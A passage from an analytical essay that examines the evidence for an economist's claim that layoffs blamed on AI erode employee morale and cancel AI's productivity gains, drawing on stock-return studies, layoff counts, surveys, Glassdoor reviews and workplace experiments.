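Here β is how strongly the share responds to the market and α is its average drift. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Suppose a share has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero, and that on the day of the layoffs the market rises by 1% and the share by 0.2%. The expected return was 1.2%, so the abnormal return was −1.0%, even though a newspaper would report that investors had welcomed the cuts. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over two or three days, in case the news leaked or investors took time to react. They then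 average across all the announcements, so unrelated news about single companies mostly cancels out.

The average stock return around the AI-attributed layoffs was close to zero. Ma does not give the figure, the number of days it covers or how his team adjusted for market movements. He also says the reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases, but this adds little to the average. If returns were spread evenly around zero, half would be negative, and counting the slightly positive ones would bring the share above half.

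An average return "close to zero" can also be large enough to matter to shareholders. If three-day abnormal returns have a standard deviation of four percentage points across firms, the average for 200 layoffs has a margin of error of about 0.55 points either way. For a company worth $20 billion, 0.55 points is $110 million.

Other research on investors' reactions is mixed. Goldman Sachs found that shares fell by about 2% on average after companies announced layoffs that they described as automation or restructuring, according to Particle.news' *Goldman Sachs Finds ‘AI’ Layoff Announcements Now Drive Stock Declines*. The falls were steeper when companies spoke of restructuring. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* cites early reports that layoffs raised share prices, and a later study in which 56% of companies that announced cuts saw their shares fall over the following months. That is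 only slightly more than half, and many other things affect a share price over several months.

Investors have been lukewarm about AI spending too. Ma mentions his team's earlier finding that announcements of AI investment did not consistently raise share prices. European evidence is a little worse for the companies. Keil, Martin and Schiereck studied 526 AI-related announcements from 2015 to 2024 in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* and found a tiny but statistically significant average return of −0.176% over three days.

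Ma concludes from the muted response that AI-attributed layoffs carry "significant hidden costs", and he thinks employees' fear is among the largest. He assumes, without defending the assumption, that the shares would have risen without such costs. There are at least two reasons they might not have.

A share price moves only on news, and investors often see layoffs coming. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its job cuts will save it $500 million in today's money, or 5% of its value. If investors already thought the cuts were 80% likely, the price includes $400 million of the savings, and the announcement adds only the remaining $100 million, or 1%. If the announcement also persuades investors that customers are buying less, and they put that loss at $100 million, the share price does not move, even if the layoffs do no harm to employees' morale.

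Goldman's analysts found some support for the bad-news explanation. Capital spending, debt and interest costs grew faster at companies that announced cuts than at others in their industry, and profits grew more slowly. Such a company may need to save money regardless of what its software can do, and investors who learn how badly it needs the savings will not bid up its shares.

Investors' reactions are also somewhat odd evidence of damaged morale. Ma thinks managers, who see their staff every day, have failed to notice how much harm the layoffs do. For the share price to reflect that harm within days, investors would have to notice what managers missed. They could, since they can read Glassdoor too, but that is a lot to assume. A more useful test, which Ma does not report in the essay, would be whether shares did worst at the companies where employee AI sentiment later fell most.

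Ma names Block, whose shares jumped, as an exception. An average share-price reaction near zero could mean that investors barely reacted to any of the layoffs, or that large gains at companies like Block cancelled out large losses elsewhere. In the second case, investors would see some AI-attributed layoffs as profitable and others as disastrous, and "layoffs defeat their purpose" would be too simple a rule for managers.

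### Why managers' optimism may predict so little

In about 10,000 transcripts of earnings calls, executives were consistently optimistic about AI, and their optimism had no significant relationship to productivity. Ma takes this to mean that the benefits of AI depend more on employee sentiment than on managers' enthusiasm.

But the first half of the finding could explain the second. If nearly every manager sounds optimistic, management tone hardly differs between firms, and something that hardly differs cannot predict much. A school that admits only pupils with top marks will find that entrance marks barely predict who does well later, even if they predict it well among all applicants. Statisticians call this range restriction, and for a simple straight-line relationship they can calculate its effect:

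restricted correlation = u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

In this formula, r is the correlation across the full range and u is the share of the original spread that remains. Suppose managers' enthusiasm would correlate at 0.30 with productivity if they all spoke freely, but the habits of earnings calls cut the spread of their tone to 30% of the original. The numerator is 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09 and the denominator is about 0.96, so the correlation falls to about 0.09.

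A team's chance of detecting a correlation of 0.09 depends on how many independent firms it has. The table gives the chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level.

| Independent firms | Chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 | Chance of detecting the restricted correlation of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 15% |
| 500 | over 99% | 56% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 84% |
| 3,200 | over 99% | over 99% |

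Ten thousand independent transcripts would be more than enough, but many of these probably come from the same companies. A listed company usually holds four calls a year, so over five years 10,000 transcripts could come from as few as 500 companies. Extra calls from the same company add little, because an enthusiastic chief executive usually stays enthusiastic from one quarter to the next, and a productive firm usually stays productive. With 500 companies, the team would miss the relationship almost half the time. With all 3,200 firms in the tracker, at about three calls each, it would almost certainly find it. The essay does not give the number of companies, and the finding on management tone means much more if there were 3,200 than if there were 500.

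Some evidence suggests that tone on earnings calls varies enough to be informative. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, also measured sentiment about AI from the calls of US public firms. They found that the growth in capital spending and research budgets came entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI. So, at least among big companies and on their measure, managers' words separate keen investors in AI from the rest. This makes range restriction a less complete explanation of Ma's result. It also fits a simple reading of that result, in which managers who are excited about AI buy more of it but don't yet get more out of it.

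Timing could produce the same result. Executives on earnings calls talk largely about the future, and a manager who expects AI to raise productivity in three years may be right even if it has not risen this year. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly bring up AI when discussing productivity on these calls, although its effects are unclear in economy-wide figures. Ma's team could check whether optimistic calls in 2022 or 2023 were followed by higher productivity in 2025.

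Even taken at face value, a significant result for employees and an insignificant one for managers do not show that employees' feelings matter more. Suppose an increase of one standard deviation in employee sentiment goes with 1.0% higher productivity, the same increase in management tone goes with 0.6%, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.4 points. Only the first is significant. But if the estimates are independent, the 0.4-point difference between them has a standard error of almost 0.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. To claim that one matters more, the team has to test the difference itself, and the essay has no such test.

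### What Ma tells managers to do

Ma's advice to train staff and share the gains with them follows from the complaints in the reviews. He expects the companies that understand the harm job insecurity does to profit most from AI.

He doesn't offer evidence that this works. The essay has no comparison between companies that trained their workers or shared the gains and companies that did neither, and employees' complaints are only a rough guide to what would make them productive. The advice is still sensible for a firm that depends on its staff to find uses for AI, because training costs far less than a botched reorganisation.

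Ma still does not want companies to delay adopting AI, though he told the *Post-Gazette* that students were right to protest against it. In the same interview, which GovTech also published as *Q&A* (2026), he forecast that AI would become cheaper than human workers in more and more professions and would create only a fraction as many jobs as it destroyed. He suggested that if unemployment reached 10%, governments could shorten the working week from 40 hours to 35 so that more people kept their jobs at the same wage level.

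These predictions are in tension with the August essay. If AI becomes cheap and good enough to do most of a job alone, a company no longer needs the goodwill of the people it dismisses, and it needs less from those who remain. Layoffs could then pay for themselves even if morale is terrible. Ma forecast mass layoffs if managers did not change their beliefs or strategy, so he may mean that companies will keep making the same mistake. But his argument is strongest while AI is a tool that employees must adopt willingly, and by his own forecast, that period may last only five or ten years.

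## Why companies kept citing AI when they cut jobs

Some chief executives already talk as if AI can do much of their employees' work alone. On 26 February 2026, Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," he told shareholders, according to Fortune (2026). The trade news site Banking Dive reported that Dorsey wrote that a much smaller team using Block's own AI tools could "do more and do it better", and that the tools were improving faster every week.

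### What the employers said

Dorsey's claim implies a large productivity gain, because 6,000 people can match the output of 10,000 only if each produces about two-thirds more. Even with a company-wide gain of 30%, the top of the range in the research that Yotzov and colleagues cite, Block would need about 7,700 people. That would justify 2,300 of the 4,000 cuts and leave 1,700 unexplained. Newer tools may be much better than those in the research. Block may also have dropped some of its work, or had more staff than it needed. It had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, and had already been cutting jobs on a rolling basis, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026).

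Dorsey also explained why he cut so many jobs at once. Repeated rounds of layoffs are "destructive to morale", he wrote in a passage quoted by the Indian news channel NewsX, and he would "rather take a hard, clear action now" than shrink the company slowly to the same size. Ma agrees that layoffs hurt morale, but Dorsey treats this as a reason to make the cuts all at once. A single large cut works only if the remaining staff believe there will be no more. Block's employees had already lived through earlier cuts, and Dorsey's statement that the tools get better every week gives them little reassurance.

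Block's shares rose by more than 20% before the market opened the next morning. Wall Street's approval gave other chief executives permission, or even an incentive, to make similar cuts, according to Axios' *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs* (2026). But investors were responding to a plan, and Block had not yet shown that it could do the work with fewer people.

Other employers cut jobs to pay for AI. Angelo's *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Meta said they needed to reduce headcount to free up cash. Meta cut 8,000 jobs, according to Founder Reports' online tracker, *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026). Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps dismissed workers find new jobs and counts announced job cuts each month, said in its April report on technology companies in general that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs,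 it was taking "the money for those roles" (quoted in investingLive, 2026).

This argument makes sense for companies that build data centres, but hardly for anyone else. More than half of the US firms that Barrero and colleagues surveyed planned to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in 2026. At $200 each, AI tools for 500 people would cost the same as one $100,000-a-year job, so these firms don't need to dismiss anyone to afford AI.

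Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, gave itself more time. In November 2026 it announced that by 2030 it would cut 20% to 30% of its jobs in product supply, partly because of AI, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). If output stays the same, each remaining worker will have to produce 25% to 43% more. That is still a large increase, but the company has four years to achieve it and can change the plan if the technology works less well than expected. With the deadline so far off, it is too early to tell whether the plan worked.

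### The charge of AI washing

Critics accuse some employers of AI washing, or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that there was "some AI washing" and some real job displacement, but that he did not know the proportions. OpenAI sells AI to employers, so he had little to gain from calling AI's effects exaggerated.

In a briefing on 7 January, economists at the consultancy Oxford Economics said they suspected some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, Fortune). A company that has hired too many people, or whose customers are buying less, looks badly run if it admits this, but modern if it says that AI can now do the work.

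They argued that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker across the economy should be growing faster, and in general it was not. This was their main evidence, and it is a fair test of mass replacement but a poor way to tell whether any one company was honest about its cuts. US employers blamed AI for about 55,000 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025. Even if AI had taken over all of those jobs with no loss of output, the economy has roughly 135 million private employees, so output per worker would have risen by only 0.04%, too little to detect in the national figures.

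Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune that a company may blame AI in the headline of a layoff announcement but write in the text only that it expects AI to cover the work. He thinks companies say this because they believe investors want to hear it. He also recalled research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to raise their share price and never carried out. Investors eventually noticed, and share prices stopped rising after such announcements.

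Nicholas Bloom, a Stanford economist who worked on the four-country survey, discussed the job cuts at a January event held by Charter, a publication about the future of work. He thought they were more likely caused by higher interest rates, tariffs, and the pressure on technology companies to meet quarterly earnings targets while spending more on AI. Microsoft and Meta gave reasons close to the last of these. So a company can truthfully say that it cut jobs because of AI even if no software does the work of the people it laid off. Ma's team found such cases too, and they are not AI washing if the employer is open about the reason. But they are not evidence of whether AI makes workers more productive.

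Employers can partly answer the charge. Dorsey wrote that Block was "already seeing it internally", and the company had built its own AI tool, Goose, so he was not relying only on products that other companies might release later. His claim would be easier to believe if Block published figures on how much work its teams did before and after they adopted the tools.

Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about AI. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, pointed out in the firm's *Challenger Report* for July 2026 that citing AI can win over investors but drive away current and prospective employees. The benefit with investors looks doubtful, since Ma found that share prices on average barely moved after these layoffs. But chief executives may well remember Block's 20% gain better than the average.

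### How many job cuts employers blamed on AI

Between January and November 2026, US employers gave AI as a reason for 142,393 announced job cuts, or 21% of the total. That was 160% more than in the same months of 2025. The table shows the count through the year. The June and September figures come from subtracting the other months from Challenger's running totals.

| 2026 | Cuts blamed on AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
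|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | 49,135 | 300,749 | 16% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August | 3,462 | 52,881 | 7% |
| September | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

AI was the most commonly cited reason for job cuts every month from March to July, but it had fallen to fourth place by August, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* (2026). CFi.CN, a financial news site in China, reported a sixteenfold jump in AI layoffs in November in the headline of *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The arithmetic is right, but the jump is measured from October, when AI layoffs were at their lowest in months.

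Challenger's monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI swung between August and November because a few big employers can make up most of a month's total. The swings don't measure how well AI tools work. Puri (2026), in *More Than 7,600 Workers Hit by Pre-Thanksgiving Layoff Announcements*, put Procter & Gamble's planned reductions at 7,000 jobs. If Challenger attributed all of them to AI, one company accounts for a third of November's figure. The share may be higher, since employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790 cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) for November. Challenger counted Procter & Gamble's cuts in a single month, although the company has until 2030 to make them.

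Oxford Economics used AI's 4.5% share of announced job cuts in 2025 to argue that AI layoffs were a minor part of job losses. That argument looks dated now that the share is 21%, but part of the rise came from a 41% fall in total announced cuts. More than half of that fall came from government, where the mass dismissals of 2025 had ended. If employers had announced as many cuts in total as the year before, AI's share would have been 12%, still well over twice the 2025 figure.

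Challenger sorts job cuts by the reason the employer gives and does not check whether that reason is true. The firm draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments, according to the exchange operator CME Group (2026). An announced cut does not always mean that someone loses a job, because it can include vacant posts and withdrawn hiring plans, and the employer may make the cut much later or never (CME Group, 2025).

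Two cases from July show that Challenger's classification of job cuts depends heavily on the employer's wording. Visa announced that it would cut 7% of its staff in an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger counted the cuts as AI. Montefiore, a Bronx hospital system, cut the jobs of 12 nurses who reviewed whether treatment was necessary, after adopting software from a company that advertises its AI. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI. Hospital leaders called that misleading, so Challenger filed the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

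The hospital case is better evidence of replacement than Visa's announcement because the task and product are named and the number of jobs is known, yet only Visa's cuts are in the AI total. The union's contract required the hospital to meet with union leaders if AI was the cause, which gave the hospital a reason to deny that it was. Challenger classed 20,219 cuts in 2025 as "possibly AI". If AI caused all of them, the true total for that year was about 75,000, and the published figure of 54,836 was more than a quarter too low. The count can therefore miss real cases as well as include false ones, and nobody knows which error is larger.

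Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast, told the trade magazine Human Resources Director that employers often start by asking what they can automate, when they should look for a business problem that AI might help to solve (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). Her point suggests that a company's claim to have cut jobs because of AI deserves some trust if the company can say which work AI now does and how it measured the result. If it speaks only of efficiency and the future, ordinary cost cutting is at least as likely an explanation.

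Even at face value, the job cuts that employers blamed on AI were few for the United States. Announced cuts of this kind averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, less than 1% of the 1.5 to 1.8 million job losses that Oxford Economics estimated for a typical month. In the week of Challenger's November report, first-time claims for unemployment benefits stood at 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). The announced cuts were also far below the half a million jobs that finance chiefs expected AI to eliminate that year, though that forecast was not limited to layoffs.

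Goldman Sachs economists also saw no wave of AI layoffs by November, though they expect AI to displace more workers after 2027 (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*).

### Why most businesses reported no effect on jobs

The US Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the latest round, between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Two years earlier the figures were 94.6%, 2.8% and 2.6%. The economist Alex Tabarrok drew attention to these answers in *AI and Employment* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution.

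The percentages probably refer only to businesses that use AI. In the earlier round, 5.4% reported a change in employment when only about 5% of all businesses used AI, which would be very unlikely if the total included non-users. If so, the Census result is more striking than the four-country survey's 89%, which counts non-users too. If 4.3% of the roughly 18% of businesses that used AI saw a change, fewer than one American business in a hundred had gained or lost staff because of AI.

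The survey result and the layoff count differ partly because they cover different periods. The Census Bureau stopped asking in February 2026, and employers announced about nine-tenths of the year's AI-attributed cuts from March onwards. In December 2025, in the middle of the survey, Challenger counted only 142 such cuts. The 95.7% therefore doesn't prove that the later announcements were false.

The survey also counts businesses that changed size, whereas the layoff count adds up the jobs companies said they would cut. Among 1,000 businesses that use AI, the Census percentages would mean that 20 shrink because of AI and 23 grow. If each of those 43 businesses loses or gains five workers, the shrinking ones lose 100 jobs and the growing ones add 115, so total employment rises by 15.

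Now suppose that one of the 20 shrinking businesses copies Block and dismisses 40 people, while nothing else changes. The shrinking businesses then lose 135 jobs in all, and total employment falls by 20 out of 100,000, or 0.02%. The survey's percentages stay the same. The news covers the 40 dismissals but not the hiring at the 23 businesses that each took on five people.

Tabarrok found essentially the same percentages when he gave more weight to businesses with more employees, so most large users of AI also reported no change. The results were similar in the four-country survey, where about 5% of executives told Bloom and his colleagues that AI had reduced their headcount, mostly by less than 5%, and 4% said that AI had increased it.

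Most businesses had also done little with AI that could replace anyone. Among businesses that used AI, 64% had changed nothing about the business to adopt it. AI supplemented or improved an employee's existing work at 44% of them, and performed a task that an employee used to do at 10%. Losing a task does not necessarily eliminate the job, because the employee usually has others. Within that 10%, though, the share reporting that AI had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. If this continues, more of these businesses may need fewer people.

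### Gartner's comparison of high and low returns

If AI makes staff redundant by doing their work, the companies where it works best should cut the most jobs. The closest thing to a published test of this is a survey by the research and advisory firm Gartner, which questioned 350 executives worldwide at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Among those whose companies had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported workforce reductions. Companies with high returns on their investment in the technology had cut staff at nearly the same rate as those with low or negative returns, Angelo reported in May.

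Gartner's 80% is far higher than the 2.0% in the Census survey, but the two surveys asked different questions. Gartner asked only about very large companies, which reorganise often. Angelo's article is also inconsistent about the reductions, describing them as unrelated to AI adoption in one place and due to automation in another. The 80% is therefore better read as the share of large companies that had tried the technology and reduced their workforce than as the share that replaced people with AI.

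Comparing companies that have high returns with those that have low ones is more useful. Suppose that there are 100 companies in each group, and that 80 in each cut jobs. Half of the 160 companies that made cuts then have high returns, and so do half of the 40 that made none. An investor therefore can't tell how well a company's AI is doing from whether it has cut staff. Fortune went further in its headline, claiming that layoffs "are failing to generate returns". Equal rates of job cuts can't show that, because nobody knows what the same companies would have earned without the cuts.

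This result is awkward for employers who argue as Dorsey does. Block may be an exception, but the typical large company's decision to cut jobs seems to have little to do with whether AI has paid off. The equal rates are what one would expect if companies cut staff to pay for AI, to copy their rivals, or for reasons unrelated to technology. Helen Poitevin, one of the Gartner analysts behind the study, called the cuts a one-time exercise "by many in small amounts", which sounds more like companies experimenting than companies that have learned to do without their staff.

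In the study, the companies with the largest gains used AI for what Gartner calls "people amplification", or making workers more productive instead of replacing them. This is close to Ma's own advice, and it comes from a different kind of evidence. However, Gartner sells technology advice to companies, and executives who are proud of their AI projects may rate both the returns and their treatment of staff too highly.

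But the equal rates are also a problem for Ma's argument. If layoffs did enough damage to cancel the benefits of AI, companies that cut jobs should be less common among those with high returns, and Gartner found hardly any difference. Two opposite effects could be offsetting each other, since good returns may lead companies to cut more jobs while the cuts reduce their returns. The sample is also small. If all 350 executives had tried the technology and split evenly into two groups, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about eight percentage points, enough to hide a moderate effect in either direction.

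Gartner also counted workforce reductions regardless of what the company told its staff, while Ma's argument is about layoffs that employers publicly blame on AI. A company that leaves a few posts empty after people retire could count towards the 80% without giving its remaining employees any reason to fear AI. To test Ma's claim, Gartner would have to compare the returns of companies that cited AI when they cut jobs with those of companies that cut jobs without citing AI.

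## Whether low morale explains the missing gains

Low morale can explain the missing gains only if layoffs blamed on AI lower morale and low morale reduces what firms get from AI. Good evidence shows that layoffs hurt morale, though little of it concerns AI. The evidence that low morale cancels AI's gains is much weaker. Also, few of the firms that saw no gains had cut jobs because of AI.

### What happens to morale after a layoff

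In *Layoffs Cast a Long Shadow*, Martin (2025), an economist at Glassdoor, matched 298,314 Glassdoor reviews to 304 large layoffs at 197 employers between March 2021 and April 2025. Martin compared reviews of the same employer before and after each layoff, adjusting for the month, the reviewer's type of job and the company's share price. In the first six months after a layoff, ratings from current employees fell by 0.16 stars out of five. They began to recover in the second year, and at that pace they would take 32 months to return to their old level.

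A drop of a sixth of a star is sizeable because 90% of employers average between 3.3 and 4.5. When former employees are included, the average rating fell by 0.13 stars, which moved the median company from the 56th percentile of employers to the 41st. Approval of the chief executive dropped by 11 percentage points, while ratings of work-life balance barely changed. Current employees used terms such as "dread" and "job security" 64% more often in the first six months, and even more often in the second year.

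These results suggest that bitter reviews from dismissed staff do little to lower the Glassdoor averages Ma uses. Former employees rate companies about half a star lower than current ones, and their share of reviews rose from 26% to 33% after layoffs. That increase lowers the average by only about 0.035 stars, so most of the fall came from people who still had their jobs. Dismissed staff may have a larger effect on comments about AI, since someone who has just lost a job to AI has more to say about it than other former employees.

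Reviewers also choose whether to write, and the number of reviews was 44% higher in the week after a layoff. If angry employees are the most likely to post, the true fall in morale is smaller than 0.16 stars. Martin cites research that found a correlation of 0.69 between Glassdoor ratings and companies' own surveys of staff engagement. That is enough to rank employers roughly, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The correlation also can't show whether reviewers are still typical of the staff just after a layoff.

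Martin counted layoffs of every kind, and they peaked in early 2023, before many employers blamed AI. The study therefore supports Ma's view that layoffs damage morale, but not the stronger claim that they do more damage when the employer blames AI. It also gives some support to Jack Dorsey's case for making Block's cuts all at once. Among the 78 employers with more than one layoff, later rounds hurt ratings about twice as much as the first round did over the first four months, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the year.

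### What workers write about AI

Comments about AI on Glassdoor went from 55% positive and 41% negative in 2025 to 43% positive and 53% negative a year later, according to Glassdoor's *Worklife Trends 2026* (2026). The share of reviews that mention AI more than tripled in the year to May. Glassdoor counts a comment as negative if it appears in the "cons" section of a review, so a complaint that the company is too slow to buy AI tools also counts as negative.

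Axios reported that a quarter of the reviews that list AI as a drawback also mention layoffs. Workers clearly connect the two, but most of these reviews don't mention layoffs. Fear of replacement was the most common complaint, at 20% of critical comments, according to HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. Another 14% were about being forced to use AI, and 13% said it distracted the company from its main business. Ma found that comments about job security were the most negative in tone, which can be true even if most complaints are about something else.

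If fear of replacement were making people unhappy at work, satisfaction should have fallen most in jobs that AI can do, such as translation and web development. Glassdoor analyzed 7.25 million reviews and found no statistically significant difference between the most exposed occupations and the rest, even among workers early in their careers. Its economists suggest that the worry has spread to people whose jobs AI can't yet do. But many employees may dislike AI at work without being unhappy there, as Ma told the *Post-Gazette*. If so, "low morale" is the wrong term for what his team measured.

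Attitudes toward AI also differ by rank. *Positional Technology* (Keum and Wang, 2026) compares Glassdoor reviews by senior and junior employees in the same firm, year and occupation. Senior employees wrote more positively about AI and linked it to strategy and productivity, while junior employees wrote more negatively and linked it to skills, careers and workplace culture. The paper also cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 76% of executives thought their employees were enthusiastic about AI, but only 31% of employees were.

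This split could explain why managers sounded cheerful on the earnings calls Ma's team analysed while reviewers did not. It also complicates comparisons between firms, because a company whose junior staff write most of the reviews will look more hostile to AI than one whose managers do, even if people at each level feel the same at both companies.

Junior staff may also lose confidence when an employer avoids layoffs but quietly stops hiring. Wei Cai of Columbia and three co-authors studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US firms, after the release of ChatGPT. Weekly job postings fell by as much as 18.9% at the firms most exposed to AI, according to Columbia Business School's *Mixed Signals* (2026). In employee reviews, approval of chief executives and views of the business outlook also fell, and junior employees' approval fell most. Reviewers increasingly complained of insecurity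 and of managers who did not explain their decisions.

Hostility is also linked to broken promises. The AI-Driven Enterprise Institute compared what large companies said about AI with what they had put in place. Axios reported that 27.5% of reviews about AI were negative at companies whose leaders had said more than the company had done, compared with 7.2% at companies that had done the work with little publicity. The institute makes no claim about cause.

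*Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg 2026, in Fortune) reports a June survey of 1,005 US employees by Software Finder. Half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, and 45% gave fear of becoming replaceable as their reason for holding back. Self-reported resistance, or even sabotage, does not show that employers produced less as a result. Workers may also resent something other than layoffs. The investment firm Apollo found slower wage growth in occupations that use AI heavily but no change in employment, and its chief economist, Torsten Slok, thinks companies are keeping the gains by holding down pay. If he is right, the gains are not missing from those companies.

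### Does low morale reduce output?

The best evidence that layoffs reduce the output of the people who stay comes from an experiment unrelated to AI. For *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behavior on Worker Productivity* (2017), Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues rented a German call centre and hired 195 people to conduct a telephone survey in two shifts, a week apart. In one group, they dismissed a random fifth of the workers between the shifts and told the rest that this was to save money. In another, they removed the same share but told the rest only that fewer people would be there. They left the third group unchanged.

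After the announced layoffs, the remaining workers' productivity was 12% lower than in the other two groups. The unannounced cut had no significant effect. What the employer said about the cut therefore mattered, and having fewer colleagues does not explain the drop. This helps Ma's argument, which is also about the reason employers give.

However, Heinz and colleagues deliberately removed the fear that Ma blames. Everyone knew there would be no work after the second shift, and the researchers paid wages at the start of each shift, so the remaining workers had no pay or future work to lose. The researchers think these workers were reacting to unfair treatment of their colleagues. In a lasting job, fear could make people work less, or work harder to avoid being dismissed next. The experiment also covers a single shift of three and a half hours, and few real employers choose at random whom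 to dismiss.

The researchers asked 43 professional personnel managers to predict the result, and on average their predictions were very accurate. This suggests that managers understand what layoffs do to the people who stay. They may cut jobs anyway because the savings are certain and the damage is hard to measure.

Mood affects output in other ways too. In a six-month study of 1,793 British Telecom call-centre workers, a one-point rise in happiness on a scale of 0 to 10 went with 12% more weekly sales, according to Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre. The researchers used the weather, which changes people's mood but not their employer's success, to separate cause from effect. Telephone sales probably depend on mood more than most work does.

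Effects anywhere near 12% would far outweigh the gain of about 1% that one could expect from the few hours a week people spend on AI. But productivity would then fall at firms that made such layoffs, and their executives would report a decrease unless they blamed the drop on something else.

Low morale could also reduce output without reducing what AI adds to it. Suppose a secure team produces 100 units a week without AI and 104 with it. If an insecure team produces 97 without AI and 101 with it, insecurity lowers output by three units, but AI still adds four. Insecurity removes most of the gain from AI only if the insecure team's output with AI is much lower, say 98. Neither call-centre study can distinguish between these cases.

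Four studies come closer because they deal with AI itself. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment on an online labour marketplace with workers who were competing for contract extensions. The workers relied less on AI when a personnel evaluator could see their AI use. As a result, they lost about one in four of the cases in which worker and AI together would have beaten the AI alone. So career worries can waste some of AI's benefit. But these workers were afraid of seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement, and an employer could address that fear by making individual AI use less visible, whether or not it had laid anyone off.

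Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, surveyed 2,257 employees and found only a weak link between fear and use. Those who feared losing status tended to use AI a little less deeply, but the relationship was not consistently significant. Varied work and the freedom to organise it better predicted whether someone used AI at all. Several of the researchers worked for technology consultancies, and a survey taken at one moment can't show what causes what. Still, if fear were the main barrier to using AI, the survey should have found a stronger link.

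Workers who see AI as a complement to their own work have increased their effort since it arrived, while those who see it as a substitute have not, according to WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market*. Ma would expect this pattern, but it would also appear if each group had simply judged its own job correctly.

Managers may also slow the adoption of AI. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, randomly assigned about 2,000 US and British managers to watch one of three two-minute videos. Those who saw a video about AI displacing workers were much less inclined to adopt or promote AI than those who saw a neutral one, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. A video about AI's productivity benefits made no significant difference on average. News of AI layoffs could therefore slow adoption even where nobody has lost a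 job, though the researchers measured only managers' intentions right after the video, not their later behavior.

### Other reasons for the link between sentiment and productivity

Ma concludes from the association between employees' sentiment about AI and productivity that hostility lowers productivity, but the cause could run the other way. Successful firms can afford good tools and pay rises, and their employees have less to fear. In Glassdoor's own analysis, Axios reported, 44% of detailed positive comments about AI came from employees who said their company was benefiting from the AI boom, a strong hint that business success improved employees' views of AI at those companies.

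Business trouble can also cause both low morale and low productivity. A company that is losing customers may cut jobs, blame AI and see its sales per employee fall, and its staff would be gloomy even if nobody had mentioned AI. Martin tried to account for this by adjusting for share prices, but employees often know about problems before investors do.

Poor training is a third possibility, and Ma's team found complaints about it in the reviews. Suppose AI raises productivity by 2% at 100 firms with good training and has no effect at 100 firms with poor training. Staff feel positive about AI at 80 of the well-trained firms and 20 of the others, but their feelings don't affect output. The 100 firms with positive staff then gain 1.6% on average, and the 100 with negative staff gain only 0.4%. A researcher who did not know about the training would see a strong link between sentiment and productivity,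 and would wrongly advise managers to work on morale.

Measuring productivity as sales per employee can also hide the damage Ma describes. If a firm with sales of $200,000 per employee dismisses a tenth of its staff and keeps its sales, the figure rises to about $222,000. If low morale then cuts sales by 5%, the figure falls to about $211,000, still 5.6% higher than before the layoffs. Output per hour among the remaining employees, on the same tasks before and after, would show the harm much sooner.

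A convincing test would need to change job security without changing anything else. Companies are unlikely to dismiss people at random, but a large one could promise randomly chosen teams that nobody would lose their job to AI for two years. It could separately choose at random which teams got a new AI tool first. Some teams would then have both the promise and the tool, some only one of them, and some neither. If the tool raised output by 4% in teams with the promise and by 1% in teams without it, fear of layoffs would be reducing the gain from AI by three percentage points.

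A moderately sized test would be enough. If a team's output typically changes by 4.5 percentage points over the period for unrelated reasons, the company would need about 70 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. It would also have to record how much each team used the tool, because Ma's explanation depends on frightened workers using it less.

Without such an experiment, the next best test is to compare firms that blamed AI for layoffs with firms that cut the same share of staff after similar sales growth but did not blame AI. The two groups may differ in other ways, but this comparison would still be much better evidence than a simple association.

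### Shallow use, slow reorganisation and bottlenecks

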